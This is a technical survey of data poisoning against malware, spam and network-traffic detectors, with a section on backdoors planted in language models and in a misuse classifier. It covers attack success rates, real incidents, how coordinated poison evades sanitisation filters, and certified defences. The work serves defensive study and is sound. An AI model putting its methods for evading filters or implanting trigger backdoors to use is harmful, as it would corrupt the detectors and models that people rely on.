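| Copies per target | Share of training set, per target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Success with Defender's labels | Success with labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
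| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The paper's summary gives the 92% success rate together with the 0.06% of the training set that each target required. But the experiment included the copies for all 60 targets at once, so the attacker controlled about 3.7% of the training set. Poisoned copies made for one target may also have helped against others.

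Two smaller experiments do have a total contamination rate of 0.06%, because each had only one target. One target was a copy of the WannaCry ransomware, and the other was the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 altered copies, all eight detectors misclassified both targets, whichever source supplied the labels. With five copies, or 0.004%, four of the eight detectors missed WannaCry. Five copies also made five detectors flag the Kaspersky program under Defender's labels and six under the labels from 13 engines. These results are better evidence that very small amounts of poison can work, although they cover only two files.

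Testing on ordinary files would not have revealed any of this, because the average F1 score was 97.4% before poisoning and never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points.

Using 13 engines lowered the success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points, a small drop given that the attacker had to fool every engine to get malware labelled benign. Getting a harmless file labelled malicious required fooling only one engine, yet with 100 copies per target this succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 97% for hiding malware. The researchers think that combining changes aimed at many engines made the harmless files less similar to their originals. If so, an attacker who aimed at just one engine might have done better.

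A test on VirusTotal showed a much larger difference between making harmless files look malicious and hiding malware. For 30 altered harmless files, the average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the ten or so that many data sets require to label a file as malware. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so a builder who counts detections would still label a typical one as malware. The changes targeted 13 engines, and VirusTotal runs more than 70. The test therefore shows that an attacker can make harmless software look malicious on the real service, but hiding malware from it remains an extrapolation.

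Both studies also assume that the altered files reach a vendor's training set. A vendor might remove near-duplicates, scan files again after a few months, or distrust files from unknown submitters. If it labels only some new files, it might not select the attacker's. The contamination rates describe what happens after the files have passed all of these steps.

### What people have observed in real systems

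The best-documented behaviour is testing rather than poisoning. Saul and colleagues mention that malware developers try early versions on public scanners. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes underground services that check a file against all the antivirus products or disguise it, with a guarantee that it will go undetected. The purpose is evasion, and neither source claims that the practice changed a trained model, but it could contaminate data by accident. If a finished version passes every engine on the day it is submitted, anyone who labels it by that day's verdicts will record it as benign.

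A case in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closer to poisoning. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, with many samples arriving on a virus-sharing platform within a short time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that the samples all had the same compile time and that someone had used an automatic tool to produce them from one original file. Some of the variants could not run but still received the family's label.

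McAfee's researchers observed mass submission and doubtful labels. One version of the case text, *added VirusTotal case-study*, also states that the samples poisoned the data that models use to identify the family. It does not name a model, give the share of training data affected or compare a detector's performance before and after. The person responsible and the motive are unknown. Someone testing a tool for disguising malware might have left much the same traces.

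In Google's account, Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly attack the labels users supply, reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is the strongest evidence of deliberate poisoning attempts against a deployed classifier, because Google operates the filter and can see who reports what. But Bursztein does not say whether any attempt changed the filter's verdicts, or what share of its training data the false reports made up.

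The allegations against Kaspersky Lab are disputed. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters that two anonymous former employees accused the company of tricking competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. According to Dark Reading (2015), they said the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013.

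The company called the accusation "meritless and false", The Daily Dot reported. Eugene Kaspersky also denied it and said his firm had itself been a victim of such attacks. The head of Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other firms, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims.

The publicised experiment with ten harmless files shows that false information can spread from one vendor to many. It does not settle the dispute, because showing that competitors copy verdicts is different from sabotaging their products. A changed verdict also does not prove that a model learned anything, because a vendor can add a file's fingerprint to a blocklist without retraining a classifier.

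None of these accounts shows that poisoned data changed a deployed model. To show that, an operator would have to find the suspicious examples, retrain the model without them and compare the two versions. Operators could do this privately, but they have little reason to publish the results.

We can therefore learn almost nothing from public incidents about how often poisoning succeeds. Observers noticed the ransomware variants and the false spam reports because there were so many of them. A targeted attack that used a hundred files and left accuracy unchanged would be much harder to notice. No one outside the companies knows how many attempts fail or how many detectors learn from public submissions.

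As a hypothetical example, suppose victims notice one in 100 successful attacks and publish one in ten of those they notice. After 500 successful attacks, there would still be about a 61% chance that no case had become public.

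## Defences from robust statistics against attackers who know them

A vendor may never notice that someone has poisoned its training data, so it needs defences that work even when it doesn't know about an attack. Robust statistics offers two: the defender can replace an estimate such as a variance with one that a few extreme examples cannot move far, or can find suspicious examples and delete them before training. Both require assumptions about what clean data look like, which an attacker who knows the defence can exploit.

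### A robust measure of spread

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) set out to protect a detector that monitors a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector records the traffic on each link every five minutes and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these measurements vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions capture most of the variation on Abilene, the American research network that supplied the data. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm if the rest of a measurement, called the residual, is too large.

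Outliers easily distort PCA because variance grows with the square of distance. If traffic in some direction has a standard deviation of 1 and 1% of the measurements move 100 standard deviations away, the variance rises from 1 to about 100. An attacker who plans to flood a route can therefore send extra traffic along it while the detector is learning. PCA then treats variation on that route as normal, and the later flood leaves only a small residual.

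Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one week of traffic and tested it on the next, simulating a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering the network at one point raised this to 28% by adding traffic that increased the average load on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38% with the same volume of added traffic.

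The 10% refers to added traffic volume, not the contamination rate, which is the fraction of measurements altered. An attacker could alter most of the week's 2,016 measurements while adding only 10% to total traffic.

The detector also retrained every week, after deleting any traffic it had flagged. In simulated traffic, an attacker who increased the load on the target links by 5% a week raised the share of floods that went undetected to 50% within three weeks. The detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic, because the previous weeks' poison had shifted its model of normal traffic.

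ANTIDOTE, the defence, makes two changes. The first replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). For measurements $r_1, \dots, r_n$ along some direction, with median $m$, the MAD is

$$\text{median of } |r_1 - m|, \dots, |r_n - m|.$$

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the data are Gaussian. When 1% of the measurements move 100 standard deviations away, the ordinary standard deviation rises tenfold, but the rescaled MAD rises by only about 1%. The MAD's breakdown point is 1/2, the highest possible. ANTIDOTE searches for the directions with the largest MAD, though it can only find them approximately, and measures them from a robust centre instead of the mean.

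The second change is to the alarm threshold. The original formula assumes Gaussian residuals, but the real ones included more extreme values than that assumption predicts. With the new directions, the formula set the threshold so low that it would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and estimates its centre and spread with the median and the MAD, so a few extreme residuals can't move the threshold far either.

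Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared the PCA and ANTIDOTE detectors across all possible thresholds. They performed similarly on clean data. When poisoning added 10% to the traffic, the tradeoff between detections and false alarms became much worse for PCA and only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. In the 2009 tests, PCA was close to random guessing when poisoning added 20%.

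The attacks in this comparison were designed to exploit ordinary PCA, so the results do not show how ANTIDOTE would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The team chose its robust version of PCA partly because that version withstood these attacks best. A few extreme values have little effect on the MAD, but modest changes to many values can shift it. Someone who sends traffic all week could change more than half of the measurements, and a breakdown point of 1/2 guarantees nothing in that case.

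### Filtering by direction

ANTIDOTE limits the influence of extreme measurements without identifying which ones are poisoned. Spectral filtering is meant to remove the poisoned examples. It relies on the fact that a small group of examples can shift an average substantially only if they lie far from the rest in a common direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

If a dataset has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about 100 from the mean, because small deviations in all the features add up. A filter that checks only distance would therefore accept a poisoned example that lies 100 from the mean in a single direction. If 1% of the training set consisted of such examples, all in the same direction, the mean would move by one standard deviation. But the variance in that direction would rise from 1 to about 100, which a filter that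 checks variance would almost certainly detect.

A poisoned share $h$ that moves the mean by $s$ adds about $s^2/h$ to the variance. If the filter allows at most 1 unit of extra variance in any direction, $s$ cannot exceed about $\sqrt{h}$, or 0.1 at 1% contamination. This limit does not depend on the number of features.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied the idea to classifiers. They filter the examples' gradients, meaning the strength and direction with which each example pushes the classifier's weights during training. The procedure is as follows:

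1. Train the classifier on all the data.
2. Calculate each example's gradient at the resulting weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient in that direction, and remove some of the highest-scoring examples.
5. Train again on what remains, and repeat until the variance is no longer suspiciously large.

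A poisoned example with an unusual feature vector can stay in the training set if it has no effect on the weights. In a linear SVM like Drebin, examples classified correctly by a wide margin have a gradient of zero.

The guarantee covers nasty noise at a contamination rate of $h$, provided that the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, whatever the weights. Training with the filter then ends at weights where the average gradient on clean data has a norm at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. Training on unlimited clean data would end where that gradient is zero.

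For an SVM, this gives a weaker guarantee about the training loss. With $d$ features, a contaminated fraction $h$ and about $d/h$ examples, the loss exceeds the best possible by at most order $h^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features and 1% contamination, the defender would need about a million examples, and the excess loss could be around 0.3. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so an excess of that size would allow many additional mistakes.

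### Why malware may look like poison

Malware features are mostly zeros and ones, and related programs share many of them. If the features were independent, the variance in any direction could not exceed 0.25, the highest variance of a single yes-or-no feature. But suppose one family makes up 1% of the training set, and its members share 200 strings that no other app contains. In the direction that combines those strings, the variance is about

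$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 200 \approx 2,$$

eight times the limit for independent features. A poisoned group of the same size and similarity would produce exactly the same variance.

Sever would give a malware family high outlier scores only if the classifier were still misclassifying it, because correctly classified files mostly have no gradient. The filter is therefore most likely to remove a new family that the detector has not yet learned. All the family's files would have similar scores, so the filter might delete them all at once.

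The SVM guarantee also requires that not too many examples lie near any one plane through the feature space. Malware data violate this condition too. If a string occurs in 0.1% of apps, the other 99.9% lie exactly on the plane where that feature is zero.

Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions of very large variance, and suggest adapting the method to account for this. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* says more generally that most robust SVM methods either don't withstand an adversary or need strong assumptions about the data or the attacker. A defence may still work when an assumption is violated, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

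### Sever on spam

The test closest to a security product used 4,137 training emails from the Enron collection, with 5,116 features each. The attacks could only add emails, which makes them weaker than the theorem allows. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated them using 96 different settings of an algorithm built to get past common filters.

A linear SVM misclassified 3% of test emails without poisoning. When attackers added emails equal to 1% of the clean set, Sever's worst error across all the attacks was 7.34%. The alternatives, including training without a filter, had worst errors ranging from 13.43% to 20.48%.

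At 3% poisoning, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Its error stayed below about 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks examined at that rate. The other six did considerably more damage because Sever had removed suspicious emails in only two rounds. In the first round, the classifier had learned to label some poisoned emails the way the attacker wanted, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. They became detectable once Sever had removed other poisoned emails. A third round reduced the error on all six attacks to 7.4% or less.

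That is a good result at 3%. Even an exhaustive search over linear rules, which would be impractical, could guarantee no better than about 5.9% error on the clean training emails. However, the experiment favoured the defender in two ways. Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded, and did not test it against new attacks designed for three rounds. They also used the true contamination rate to calculate how many emails to remove. A vendor would not know that rate, and underestimating it could leave much of the poison in place.

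A filter can make poisoning more harmful if it mainly deletes good examples, because the remaining poison then has more influence. In a separate regression experiment on drug data, most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter for this reason.

### A bound for filters that delete outliers

Most filters are simpler than Sever. They delete the most unusual examples and train once on the rest, a method called data sanitisation. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage any attack could do to a classifier protected this way, instead of testing it against known attacks.

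Suppose the attacker adds a number of examples equal to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean set. The filter accepts only examples in some permitted region $F$. For any weights $w$, let $L(w)$ be the average loss on the clean training data. Then the loss of the classifier trained on the poisoned data is at most about

$$\min_w \left[ L(w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(w; x, y) \right],$$

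where $\ell(w; x, y)$ is the loss on one example $x$ with label $y$.

Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. For any other weights $w$, this total cannot exceed the expression in brackets, however the attacker chooses the poison. The trained classifier's total therefore cannot exceed that expression either. Since losses are never negative, the same bound holds for its loss on the clean examples alone.

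If some $w$ has a clean loss of 0.06 and a loss of at most 3 on every permitted example, then poison equal to 3% of the clean set can raise the loss to at most 0.15. For an SVM, this also limits the error on the clean training data to 15%. If the permitted region contains an example with a loss of 30, the bound is 0.96, which is almost useless. A filter is therefore useful to the extent that it excludes examples on which a good classifier would have a very high loss.

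The bound assumes that the clean training set is large enough for its loss to predict the loss on new data, and that deleting outliers does not remove clean examples that matter much to the classifier. The second assumption is doubtful for malware. In the paper's illustrations, the filters remove the 30% of each class furthest from its average. A vendor that did this with 10,000 malware files would lose 3,000, which might include every example of hundreds of small families.

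Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true average of each class, which no real defender has. On two image collections, none of the attacks they considered raised the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean set, and the bounds guaranteed an error of at most 7% on one collection and 10% on the other. But on film reviews, poison equal to 3% of the clean set raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many irrelevant features, so an attacker can do a lot of damage with points the filter accepts.

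A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. With such a filter, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the image classifiers at up to 5% added poison. At 30%, an attacker could shift the filter's averages as well as the classifier, and the error on one image collection reached 40%. The 7% bound no longer applied because it assumed that the attacker could not influence the filter.

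### Poison placed where the filters accept it

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five common filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). The filters removed examples that

- lay far from the average of their class;
- lay far from it along the line between the two class averages;
- had a high loss under a classifier trained on all the data;
- fitted poorly into the main directions of variation in the data;
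- had no close neighbours.

These filters stopped every existing attack that the researchers tried, but those attacks had not been designed to evade filters. The researchers then designed new attacks to evade them, assuming an attacker who also knew the clean training data, the test set and the training method. With the filters in place, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean set raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The researchers also found strong attacks that did not require knowledge of the test set.

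Such attacks are possible because examples that each look normal can together change what the classifier learns. Training stops when the pushes of all the examples on the weights balance. Suppose the pushes of 100,000 clean examples balance when the classifier has learned the right rule, and an attacker adds 3,000 examples that each push by one unit in the same direction. Thousands of clean examples may push just as hard, so no poisoned example would look unusual on its own. The clean pushes cancel out because they point in different directions, but the poisoned ones add up to 3,000 units and move the weights until the clean examples push back equally hard.

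Coordinated examples can also change the standard a filter applies to them. An odd example is no longer isolated once a few similar ones surround it. If the classifier learns to fit a group of poisoned emails, those emails have a low loss, but the clean emails they contradict may have a high one, so a loss-based filter may delete the clean emails. The filter based on the main directions of variation has the same weakness as the PCA traffic detector, because the poison helps determine those directions.

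Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker facing a linear SVM may need only two distinct poisoned examples, one for each class, repeated many times. This holds if any mixture of two permitted examples with the same label is also permitted. Deleting exact duplicates would stop the simplest version of this attack, but a malware vendor can't treat every cluster of near-copies as suspicious, because real malware families also consist of near-copies.

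Penalising large weights more heavily does not reliably protect a classifier, even though it limits the influence of any one example. Koh and colleagues found that it could make the classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier became less able to fit the poisoned examples without changing how it classified other examples.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that common filters fail because they assume poison lies far from clean data. Sever does not need each poisoned example to be an outlier in the usual sense, which may be why it did much better on the same email collection. But the Sever experiment used attacks from an algorithm that Koh and colleagues had developed to evade the older filters. The comparison therefore favours Sever, and attacks designed against it might do more damage.

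SecureLearn, a newer defence (Paracha, 2026), combines sanitisation with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data. Its accuracy stayed above 90% under three poisoning attacks, with several kinds of model. The five filters had also beaten every available attack until someone designed attacks to evade them. Unless the three attacks took SecureLearn into account, this result is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

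### Three causes of failure

A filter can fail because the attacker controls too much of the data being filtered, as with the image classifiers that withstood 5% added poison but not 30%. The attacker's share can be far higher among one month's new labels than in the full archive. Filtering the new labels together with the archive would lower that share, whereas training on a random subsample would leave it about the same.

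A filter can fail at much lower poisoning rates, or with no attacker at all, if the clean data violate its assumptions. A vendor can check for this by running the filter on files it has vetted by hand. If most of the deleted files come from a few genuine malware families, the problem lies in how the features represent those families, and reducing the contamination will not solve it. The vendor might need different features, or a filter that expects clean data to form clusters.

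The third cause is that the target can be too rare for the method to protect. Suppose an attacker adds ten files to a set of 100,000, all labelled "benign" and sharing 200 strings with a malware family that has fewer than ten genuine examples. The poisoned files outnumber the genuine ones, so a detector that follows the majority will miss the family. But they add only about 0.02 to the variance along the direction they share, less than a tenth of what one common string can add. That gives a spectral filter no basis for removing them, and a filter strict enough to remove them would delete much of the clean data first.

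This failure can occur even when the contamination rate is tiny and the clean data meet all the theorem's conditions, because the theorem limits only the average loss. To notice the damage, the vendor would have to test each family separately, as Shapira and colleagues did.

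## Certificates, and whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

A vendor needs a certificate to check whether a few poisoned files changed the verdict on one program. A certificate is a proved lower bound on the number of training changes needed to alter one prediction, which a bound on average loss does not provide. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to compute certificates for almost any learning algorithm, including neural networks, by training many small models and counting their votes.

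### Turning a vote into a guarantee

Suppose a vendor has a million labelled files. A fixed rule assigns each file to one of 1,001 parts, so each part holds about 1,000 files. The vendor trains a separate model on each part. When a new file arrives, all 1,001 models classify it and the majority decides.

If 700 models vote "malware" and 301 vote "benign", the verdict is malware. An attacker who inserts one file into the training set changes one part, so at most one model is affected, and at worst it switches its vote from malware to benign. After 199 insertions, malware still leads by at least 501 votes to 500, but 200 insertions could reverse the verdict. The certificate is therefore 199 changes, or about 0.02% of the whole training set.

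In general, if the winning label has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the certificate is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{a-b}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

with $b$ raised by one if ties go to the runner-up. Removing a file also changes only one part. Altering or relabelling a file counts as two changes, because the old version may leave one part while the new version enters another. A certificate of 199 therefore covers only 99 altered or relabelled files.

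The rule that assigns files to parts may depend only on the file and its label. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which converts each example into a number. If the vendor instead assigned files in order of arrival, one inserted file would move every later file into a different part and could change all the models. Training must also produce the same model every time it is run on the same part.

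The proof of the targeted-poisoning rates for a fixed training set also relies on splitting the data and taking a vote, but it bounds an average error. With certificates, the votes on each file give the vendor a separate guarantee for that file.

### What the certificate assumes and what it covers

The proof only counts parts, so it holds even if the clean files are not independent, for example if they include 500 variants of one program. If two training sets differ by 199 insertions or removals, at least 802 of the 1,001 parts are identical, and so are the models trained on them.

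The guarantee therefore holds against sample-adaptive attackers, even if they know every training file, the assignment rule and the file they want misclassified. It also applies when a vendor has only a training set that may already contain poison. If the attacker made at most 199 changes, training on the clean set would have produced the same verdict.

Retraining on files chosen by active learning can use up this budget quickly. One poisoned file may change the detector and thus the 400 files it selects the following month. The training set could then differ by hundreds of files from the one the vendor would have had without the attack, and the certificate has to cover every difference. A selection rule that ignores the detector's output would avoid this problem.

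Each certificate covers the prediction for one input. The next file might split the models 510 to 491, which gives a certificate of only nine.

Certificates do not prevent evasion, because the ensemble votes again when a malware author edits a program. They do limit backdoors to some extent. If a clean ensemble would flag a file carrying the trigger by 700 votes to 301, 199 poisoned examples cannot change that result. Certificates give no protection if the trigger would have fooled the clean ensemble. Research on certificates specifically for backdoors continues, for example in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

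A certified verdict can also be wrong. Suppose a malware family has only 50 files in the training set. At least 951 of the 1,001 models then train on none of them. If those 951 models classify the family as benign and the other 50 label it malware, the ensemble misses the family with a certificate of 450. That certificate guarantees only that poisoning up to that limit won't change the ensemble's wrong verdict.

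### The price in accuracy

Even a unanimous vote gives a certificate of only half the number of parts. To certify a contamination rate of $h$ in a set of $N$ files, the vendor needs at least $2hN$ parts, which leaves each model with at most

$$\frac{N}{2hN} = \frac{1}{2h}$$

files. At a rate of 1%, that is 50 files per model, however large the collection. At 0.1% it is 500.

Whether such small parts are enough depends on the task. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions or removals at which the ensemble provably still classifies half the test images correctly.

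| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate (share of whole set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 (0.75%) |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 (0.85%) |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 (0.018%) |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 (0.010%) |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 (0.051%) |
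| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 (0.010%) |

Splitting the data more finely helped with digits but hurt with photographs and signs, because the models became too weak to agree.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the training data. This raised the median certificate for photographs to 392 relabelled images, with an accuracy of 89.0%. A malware vendor could not rely on these larger certificates, since attackers write many of the files in its collection.

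Certification looks difficult for malware classifiers. Certifying 0.1% contamination of the EMBER benchmark's 600,000 training files would require splitting them into at least 1,200 parts of 500 files. A family of 1,000 files, about the average in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, would contribute fewer than one file per part, so most of the 1,200 models might miss it.

Two later defences, BagFlip (2022) and PECAN (2023), come with certificates computed on malware data. Earlier work on security detectors offered estimates instead. Bhargava (2019), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, estimated how many poisoned samples an attacker would need to get past three kinds of anomaly detector, and checked the estimates on standard test data. Such estimates help with risk analysis, but a cleverer attack might still need fewer samples.

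### Finite Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate is calculated for the worst case, in which every poisoned file moves one vote from the winning label to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this worst case by using each file to train several models.

If the vendor used each file ten times, it would split the data into 10,010 small parts and train 10,010 models, each on ten parts. Every model would still see about 1,000 files, and every file would reach ten models. Suppose the models vote 7,000 to 3,010 for malware, a lead of 3,990. A poisoned file that turned ten malware votes into benign ones would reduce that lead by 20, so the certificate would again be 199.

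But the ten models that share a file usually include some that already vote benign. If three of them do, the attacker can change only the other seven votes, which reduces the lead by 14. If every group of ten split that way, the certificate would be about 285.

The improvement is smaller in practice because the proof assumes that the attacker targets the groups with the most malware votes. For a given number of changes, Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images with a certified correct verdict by at most 3.05 percentage points on digits, 3.87 on photographs and 4.77 on traffic signs. With the same amount of data per model, its certificates should never be worse than the original method's, but in this example the vendor has to train ten times as many models.

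### The lethal dose conjecture

Better voting schemes may not raise certificates much further. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that any defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate at most on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones, where $n$ is the number of clean examples the most efficient learning algorithm needs to classify a given input reliably.

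For an input that takes 1,000 clean files to learn, a training set of a million files could tolerate on the order of 1,000 insertions or removals, or 0.1%. Collecting more data would raise the tolerable number but not the share, which stays near $1/n$. Intuitively, once one file in 1,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 files contains about one poisoned file. Unlike the certificates, the conjecture assumes that the clean examples are independent. It also assumes that the attacker knows their distribution and can both insert and remove examples.

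If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most efficient learning algorithm is already close to the best possible defence. With 1,000 files per part, the hypothetical ensemble had a certificate of 199, about a fifth of $N/n$. A better way to increase tolerance would then be to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically varied copies of the images, which roughly doubled the certificates on photographs and more than tripled them on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

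They analysed three cases mathematically:

- In the easiest, the examples already form $k$ perfect clusters, and the algorithm only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. It needs on the order of $k$ clean examples, and an attacker needs on the order of $N/k$ changes.
- In the hardest, there are $m$ unrelated inputs whose labels the algorithm has to memorise. It needs on the order of $m$ examples, and the attacker needs on the order of $N/m$ changes, enough to overwhelm the evidence about one input. A malware family that resembles no other is in much the same position.
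- In the third, each of $k$ classes has a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm needs at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ examples, and on the order of $\Delta N/k$ changes are enough for the attacker. Here $\Delta$ is close to 0 when the input lies almost as near to the centre of another class as to its own.

The Gaussian result gives only a minimum for $n$. If the algorithm needs many more examples than that, $N/n$ can be far below the number of changes the attacker has to make. For example, suppose antivirus engines independently label copies of one program "malware" 51% of the time and "benign" 49% of the time. An algorithm needs about 4,100 labels to identify the more common one with 90% reliability. With a million labels, $N/n$ is about 240. But "malware" leads by about 20,000 votes, so an attacker who can only add labels must add about that many false ones to cancel the lead. A majority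 vote therefore withstands about 80 times as many false labels as $N/n$, and this ratio grows as the lead shrinks. For noisy labels, the conjecture seems too pessimistic as stated.

Suya and colleagues object that the conjecture can also be too pessimistic when the attacker only adds examples and aims to reduce overall accuracy. The conjecture concerns how many poisoned examples it takes to break a single prediction. If a million files come from 1,000 equally common and unrelated families, about 1,000 false labels could hide one family, but hiding half of the families would take about 500,000. They also point out that $n$ is usually unknown, which makes the conjecture hard to apply to a real detector.

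### A near-constant number in language models

Experiments on language models suggest that a successful attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, not a fixed share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They generally trained larger models on proportionally more text.

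The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to implant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the result.

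The same pattern held when existing models were trained further. In one experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor required. Additional training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The lethal dose conjecture seems to predict something different, since $N/n$ grows with the training set. It is compatible with this result partly because it sets a limit for the best possible defence, and these models were trained without one. If 1,001 models were each trained on a separate thousandth of the text and then voted, 250 poisoned documents could affect at most 250 votes, but each model would probably be much worse.

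Another part of the explanation may be that the clean data contained almost nothing to contradict the backdoor. As a rough rule, suppose an attacker needs enough examples to outnumber any contradictory clean examples, plus a fixed number $c$ for the model to learn the association at all. If a share $p$ of the clean data contradicts the poison, the number is about

$$pN + c.$$

A malware family that makes up 0.5% of the data contributes 500 files that contradict the poison in a set of 100,000, and 5,000 in a set of a million. An attacker who wants to hide the family has to add poisoned files in proportion, so the share matters. A random trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so $p$ is zero and only the number $c$ matters. This rule leaves out differences between models, such as that larger ones tend to learn from fewer examples.

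### Why the result may not carry over to detectors

By this reasoning, the language-model result has little bearing on attacks that aim to lower a detector's overall accuracy or hide a common malware family. It is more relevant to backdoors and to files that resemble nothing in the clean data. Even in those cases, the number of poisoned examples needed may depend on how the detector learns.

Drebin's linear rule provides a simple example, because the constant $C$ in its training objective sets how much each example counts. Suppose a string appears only in $m$ poisoned files, all labelled "benign", and the malware that will carry it would otherwise score $s$. If the other weights stay fixed, training can push the string's weight down to about $-mC$, so the malware passes once

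$$m > \frac{s}{C}.$$

The training set size $N$ does not appear in this condition. If the vendor keeps $C$ constant as the training set grows, the attacker needs a constant number of files. If the vendor minimises the average loss, $C$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and the attacker needs a constant share. This routine scaling choice can therefore determine whether the number or the share of poisoned files matters.

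Language models and malware classifiers also differ in who controls the labels. An attacker who poisons a language model's training text writes both the trigger and the unwanted response. A malware author usually does not assign the labels, and the backdoor that Shapira and colleagues built from correctly labelled files took tens of thousands of them.

The language-model experiments also tested a narrow set of behaviours. Anthropic describes the main result as applying to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors implanted during initial training would survive realistic safety training. A detector retrained monthly on recent files may also forget a backdoor unless the attacker keeps supplying poisoned files.

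The most direct evidence comes from a misuse classifier built on a language model. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a near-constant number of examples was also enough to poison this classifier, although they tested only a fourfold range of training-set sizes and assumed the attacker was an insider. Most experiments on malware detectors vary the number of poisoned examples but keep the training set the same size, so they cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

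### Budgets measured in time

Limiting the number or share of poisoned examples is unreliable if an attacker can produce new files with almost no effort. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures the attack in time. Its earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between the first and last poisoned examples. Within limits on earliness and duration, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples.

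Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model for each period and takes a vote among the most recent ones. Suppose a vendor trains one model on each month's files and uses the latest 24. If the models vote 18 to 6 for malware, an attack confined to five months can change at most five votes, which leaves malware ahead 13 to 11. The attacker could submit a million files in those months without changing the verdict. If each model trained on three months of files, a five-month attack could affect seven models, because the training periods would overlap.

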